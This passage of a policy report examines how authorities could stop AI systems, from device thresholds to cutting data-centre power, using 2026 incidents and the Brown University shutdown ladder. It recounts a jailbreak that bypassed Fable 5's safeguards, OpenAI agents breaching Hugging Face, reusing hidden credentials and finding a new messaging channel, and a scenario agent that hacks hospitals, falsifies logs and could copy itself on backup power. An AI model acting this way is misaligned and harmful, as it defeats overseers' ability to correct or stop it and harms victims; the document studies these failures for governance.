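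Some systems will also combine a device with a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a service that answers a question on the user's device when a local model is good enough and otherwise sends it to the cloud. In the simulation, this cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 per cent compared with sending every question to the cloud, so companies have a strong reason to build such services. An order that stopped the cloud model would leave the local one answering the easier questions. A report that counted only accelerators in data centres would show the service shrinking as work moved to devices, even if its users noticed no change.

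### Options for devices below the threshold

The simplest option is to exempt small devices. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI hope that a halt could leave consumer computers alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities come to need very little computing.

For those circumstances, Scher and colleagues list an option to "monitor or restrict consumer compute", which would mean limiting sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs and possibly requiring monitoring on some of them. They rate its technological readiness as low, the grade for ideas without a working prototype. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they also consider it morally undesirable.

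Regulating vendors would be much less intrusive. A law could require the makers of phones, laptops and operating systems to report which models they build in and on how many devices, and to keep a tested way of disabling those models. App stores could do the same for the apps they distribute. This would make a small number of companies responsible for the largest groups of identical local models. It would not cover model files that people download and run without an app store, which most desktop computers allow. The disabling mechanism would also be a new target for attackers, who could take it over and turn off a feature on millions of devices.

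The remaining option is to control which weights become public. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open model release as highly ready because there is no technical obstacle, but their rating doesn't cover political obstacles. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open models, so a limit in one country would leave their models available. A limit also comes too late for models already released. Alexander, whom Ansari cites, argues that capable open-weight models have made control through computing bottlenecks partly obsolete. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, warns that restricting open models without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

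Barnett and colleagues mention weights that run only on particular hardware. With these, a developer could license a model to a customer without worrying that a leaked file would run elsewhere. They rate this as low in readiness too.

### Should rules accept the gap?

One argument for not regulating small devices is that the best local models are still less capable than frontier models, and a gaming card that serves one person cannot do the work of a data centre that serves thousands. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and adequate defences exist.

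The burden on ordinary users is a stronger reason. Puri estimated the computing needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images, by timing each task on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Ten V100s would be more than enough for any of them. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and, at their rated speed, amount to about 1.3 H100-equivalents. Puri then measured five legitimate workloads, including protein research, call-centre transcription and spam detection, and every one needed more computing than any of the campaigns. Lowering a threshold far enough to cover any of the campaigns would therefore cover all five legitimate workloads first.

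Puri nonetheless argues against complacency, because the harm from a campaign doesn't always grow with its size. The simulated disinformation campaign was modelled on one during the Brexit referendum, with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts, which is a small job for a modern chip. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models below 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns well, but expects that they will soon be able to.

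The other argument against accepting the gap is that each chip can do more every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. They note that the minimum size of monitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same protection. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.2 after four, which is within the range of home computers. This is one reason they want to restrict research on more efficient training as well as hardware.

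*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model in which additional computing brings diminishing returns and the advantage of very large models shrinks over time. If that is right, limits on total computing may not prevent ordinary users from getting frontier abilities. The paper also cautions that AI is changing quickly. Epoch measured a lag of several months, which does not yet show that the gap is disappearing.

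The gap matters little for reporting, since a register of laptops would be enormous and vendors could supply the useful totals. It matters much more for shutdown, because no order can recall a downloaded model. The last chance to keep all the copies within reach is when the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Even if a developer finds a dangerous ability in a frontier model and keeps the weights private, Epoch's figures suggest that a model with similar test scores could run on gaming cards within about a year. Puri's other proposals, such as better fraud detection and tighter control of the laboratory materials needed for a biological attack, would still work then, because they do not depend on finding the devices.

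## Evidence from actual shutdowns and scenario studies

The best-documented shutdowns of 2026 all involved models that one company controlled, so none of them tested whether anyone could recall a copy from a stranger's computer. Each time, the company had to act quickly and defined what to stop by model, group of users or type of work, not by chips or instances. Hardware matters more in studies of hypothetical emergencies, because those studies assume that the company cannot or will not act.

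### Claude Fable 5: an order about users that stopped a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

The US government's directive arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could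 have kept its American customers connected, but the model would then have kept running.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers led to the order. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, having found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, customers could have done everything in the Amazon report with models that stayed online. But the published assessment is one-sided, because it comes from the company that wanted the order lifted and, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

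Anthropic responded by adding a new classifier to the software around the weights. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A narrower order might have blocked only security-related requests until the new classifier was ready, but it would have relied on the kind of safeguard that the researchers had just bypassed.

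The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and access came back in stages. The government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The public got Fable back on 1 July, first on Anthropic's platforms and later through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports. So on 30 June the same underlying model was available to those organisations but not to the public. An inspector who found its weights loaded on a server that day could not have told from the hardware whether Anthropic was complying.

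The case is poor evidence of how quickly a shutdown can happen, because Anthropic published the minute the order arrived but not the minute the last customer lost access. Anthropic also did not say in its two posts whether the replicas unloaded the weights or only stopped receiving requests, and it did not mention a government inspection in either post.

### OpenAI's containment after the Hugging Face incident

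OpenAI's first measures in response to the break-in at Hugging Face were too narrow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June 2026, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents' heavy use brought down an internal service that test machines installed software from. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

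That outage interrupted the agents because they depended on the service, but engineers were working to restore it, and the models and their tasks were still there when it came back. A deliberate shutdown would have the same result if an authority disabled one component that a model relied on and left the operator free to repair it.

Hugging Face meanwhile stopped the agents on its own servers and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but it had no control over the models and could protect only itself. The agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping runs of the evaluation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

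The company then extended the shutdown to the internal model that had driven most of the activity. According to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also delayed other training runs. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the break-in, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. It could end the evaluation without withdrawing every model involved.

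Most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the runs. Twenty-two days passed between the alert on 27 June and the decision on 19 July. An authority that wanted to intervene when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion would not have known which company to give orders to, because OpenAI itself made the connection only four days later.

The containment is the part of the incident with the least outside evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what OpenAI stopped from 19 July onwards comes from the company itself, although it says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

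OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. In June, an evaluation continued unless staff decided to stop it. Now, according to Axios, an AI monitor notifies responders when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

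### A pause defined by activity

The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. A replica of one of these models could still answer questions from its weights alone, but it could not run programs or use other tools.

Switching off servers would be a clumsy way to carry out such a pause because the same replica can serve both kinds of request, so the operator has to filter requests instead. An auditor would need to see records of the filtering and agree with the company on what counts as a tool and which models are the "most capable".

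| What stopped | Who decided | What defined the scope | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The US government, then Anthropic | Foreign users in the order, two products in practice | Anthropic's other models |
| Evaluation runs, July | OpenAI | One activity | OpenAI's public products |
| The internal model, July | OpenAI | One set of weights | Other models |
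| Training, evaluation and tool use, September | OpenAI | Three activities by a group of models | Inference without tools |

A report on each company's accelerators could have looked the same before and after all four stops. For example, chips that no longer served Fable could serve another Anthropic model the same evening.

These companies either obeyed an order or acted voluntarily. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government but complied. The cases therefore provide no evidence about operators that hide replicas, and little about how quickly an outsider could confirm a shutdown.

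### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity when cooperation has ended. It covers only US sites where models are running for use. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than training sites.

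The paper ranks the possible responses in six steps, with power cuts last because they are the most costly and least precise. This report adds the table's column on what stops, to show which unit each step applies to.

| Rung | Who acts | What stops | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | Nothing yet | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
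| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | An agent's access | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | The copies the developer controls | Other copies are running on someone else's machines |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | A building | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
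| 5. Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | A building's connections | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | A building's outside power supply | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computing abroad |

The Hugging Face incident supports the paper's doubts about the first two rungs. OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. The security team then revoked credentials, but the agents found other credentials. The third rung worked because the model was on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Neither that incident nor the Fable case tested the last three rungs.

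Tests of monitoring also give reason to doubt the first rung. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its sabotage-monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result does not show how often the system would miss a real one.

According to Colgan and colleagues, an authority would need the sixth rung only if the earlier ones failed. They could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the system had turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because the people in charge did not agree in time that they had lost control.

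The paper argues that the four failures are not independent. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, and feed them false monitoring data. If each failure had a one-in-ten chance of happening and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases. But if one system could cause all four, the relevant probability would be the chance of facing such a system, which might be much higher.

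The argument is sound as a warning against multiplying small probabilities. It does not show that a system could cause all four failures at once, and nobody has documented a real case in which one did.

### A licensed model on leased machines

The paper's main scenario involves a moderately capable system on identifiable hardware, and no threat to civilisation. If civilisation were threatened, the authors expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

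A developer licenses the weights of a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased computing capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers keep or rent machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

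The third rung fails because the licence gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware. The second rung fails because the agent has created more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list. The firm doesn't notice because the agent falsifies its logs.

The hardware thresholds could fail in this scenario. The firm might lease as few as eight H200s, which are enough to run V4-Pro and fall below both of MIRI's limits. Even if the building were registered because of its other tenants, there might be no record of which model the firm was running. Colgan and colleagues list difficulty locating an agent as one of five failure modes for a shutdown order. Solving that problem requires a record of where a model is running, which neither a training threshold nor a national total of chips provides.

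The scenario also depends on choices a developer could make differently. If the model's licence had to be renewed online, the developer could stop the model remotely, as long as the agent could not remove the licence check. The colocation company could also switch off the leased machines once it learned what was happening. An authority would have to go further up the ladder only if the company refused, could not be reached or was compromised.

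The last condition concerns copying. Colgan and colleagues deliberately consider agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, though they acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. They think a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They are pessimistic about cutting power even in their own scenario, where it is more likely to work.

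### Cutting the power

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and legally cut its electricity. Grid rules were not designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility, or for a danger that starts in one computing centre and affects people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved would not act, the realistic route would be through the courts, but the agent might have copied itself by the time a court acted.

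Shutdown sounds much easier in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, where Michael Vermeer of RAND says that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy" because someone could pull a plug. The two views are compatible because Vermeer is describing the physical act, which is simple for a person with access to the building and permission to do it. Colgan and colleagues ask how an official gets that permission against the owner's wishes. Their answer is a legal interpretation that no court has tested, and they set out a research agenda for the remaining uncertainties.

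A lawful order to the utility to cut power might still leave the machines running. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, report two such events in Virginia. About 70 data centres left the grid in July 2024, and about 40 switched simultaneously to backup sources in February 2025 when a high-voltage line malfunctioned.

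During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators so that homes could have more power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). A data centre that can do this can also keep running after an order to disconnect it from the grid.

A few hours of backup power could be enough to defeat such an order. At the download speeds NVIDIA assumes for V4-Pro, an agent able to copy a model of that size to another site would finish in that time.

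Some companies are also building their own main power supply. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. To stop a site that generates enough electricity for itself, an authority would have to deal with the turbines' operator or fuel supplier, so a shutdown procedure that ends with cutting grid power would need another step.

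A contract can give a utility powers that the law does not. A 25-year agreement that the state's regulator approved in August 2026 lets Georgia Power reduce the supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 of 3,200 MW when demand is high, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*. The agreement is for grid emergencies, but a similar clause could let a utility reduce power in an AI emergency without going to court.

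A partial cut would still be a poor way to stop a model. The campus would keep 2,200 MW, enough for more than 140,000 eight-accelerator servers if each draws 15 kW including cooling (an assumed figure). The operator would choose which servers to keep on, and a single one can hold a model the size of V4-Pro.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism does not fully apply to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain technical means of stopping their models. But the requirement would fall on large companies that offer the technology to others. In the Brown scenario, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer would have no control over the agent.

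### RAND's studies of loss of control

The Brown paper uses the definition of loss of control from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). The term means a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse and ordinary failure, where there is an owner whom an authority can order to act. The Fable suspension was a response to possible misuse, so its smooth execution is little evidence of how a shutdown would go in a loss-of-control emergency.

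RAND's report covers preparing for and responding to such emergencies in general, whereas the Brown paper examines one response, cutting the power, in detail. Somani and colleagues recommend, among other things, that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. A developer that followed this recommendation might, for example, keep a way to stop licensed models remotely, and the Brown scenario would then end at the third rung.

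Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The paper examines three extreme options:

- A nuclear-scale disruption of electronics through a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
- Specialised "tool AI" sent against the rogue system.

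The first two do not require anyone to find a particular instance, but they cause enormous damage because they affect every device or connection within reach. The Brown scenario is more useful for choosing a hardware unit because the machines that needed to be shut down could still be separated from the rest.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes another exercise, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Participants know they are in a game, so their choices are weak evidence about a real crisis. Their need for attribution is more credible because the Hugging Face incident had the same problem. Officials cannot choose between stopping a model, a server or a building until they know whose agents they are dealing with.

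### Who else loses service

Shutting down any unit on the ladder affects someone besides the target. To compare the units, suppose that the firm in the Brown scenario leases four of the 400 servers in a colocation building.

| What the authority stops | Does the agent stop? | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's known credentials | Perhaps not, because it has others | Few people |
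| The base model on the developer's machines | No, the fine-tuned copy is elsewhere | All the developer's customers for that model |
| The four leased servers | Yes, if no copy runs elsewhere | Users of the firm's other work on them |
| The building, including backup power | Yes, on the same condition | Tenants using the other 396 servers |

The leased servers are the smallest unit that reliably includes the agent, and the colocation company can identify them from its records. Without the company's help, an official outside the building can disconnect only the whole site, where 99 per cent of the servers are unrelated to the emergency.

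Stopping a hosted model avoids disrupting unrelated tenants but can affect far more people. Anthropic objected that the government had forced it to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly withdrawing a model could disrupt business workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because large ones can afford to use several models. Both work for companies that sell security products, but their concerns are consistent with the Fable case, where customers had to switch to another model or wait.

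Disconnecting a very large site could also endanger the grid. The 40 Virginia data centres had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, and the sudden fall in demand forced the grid operator to act quickly to avoid serious damage. OpenAI equates 1,000 MW with the average use of about 700,000 homes, so its planned 3,200 MW campus in Georgia would use as much as 2.2 million homes. Abruptly disconnecting that one site could disrupt the grid more than the Virginia event did. The utility could lower the supply gradually, but that would give the agent more time before it lost power.

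Shutting down a building may hurt other tenants more than the AI service it targets. A large AI service often has a second site, so its model may keep answering requests from another state unless someone has first disabled failover. Meanwhile, a small tenant may stay offline because it has no second site.
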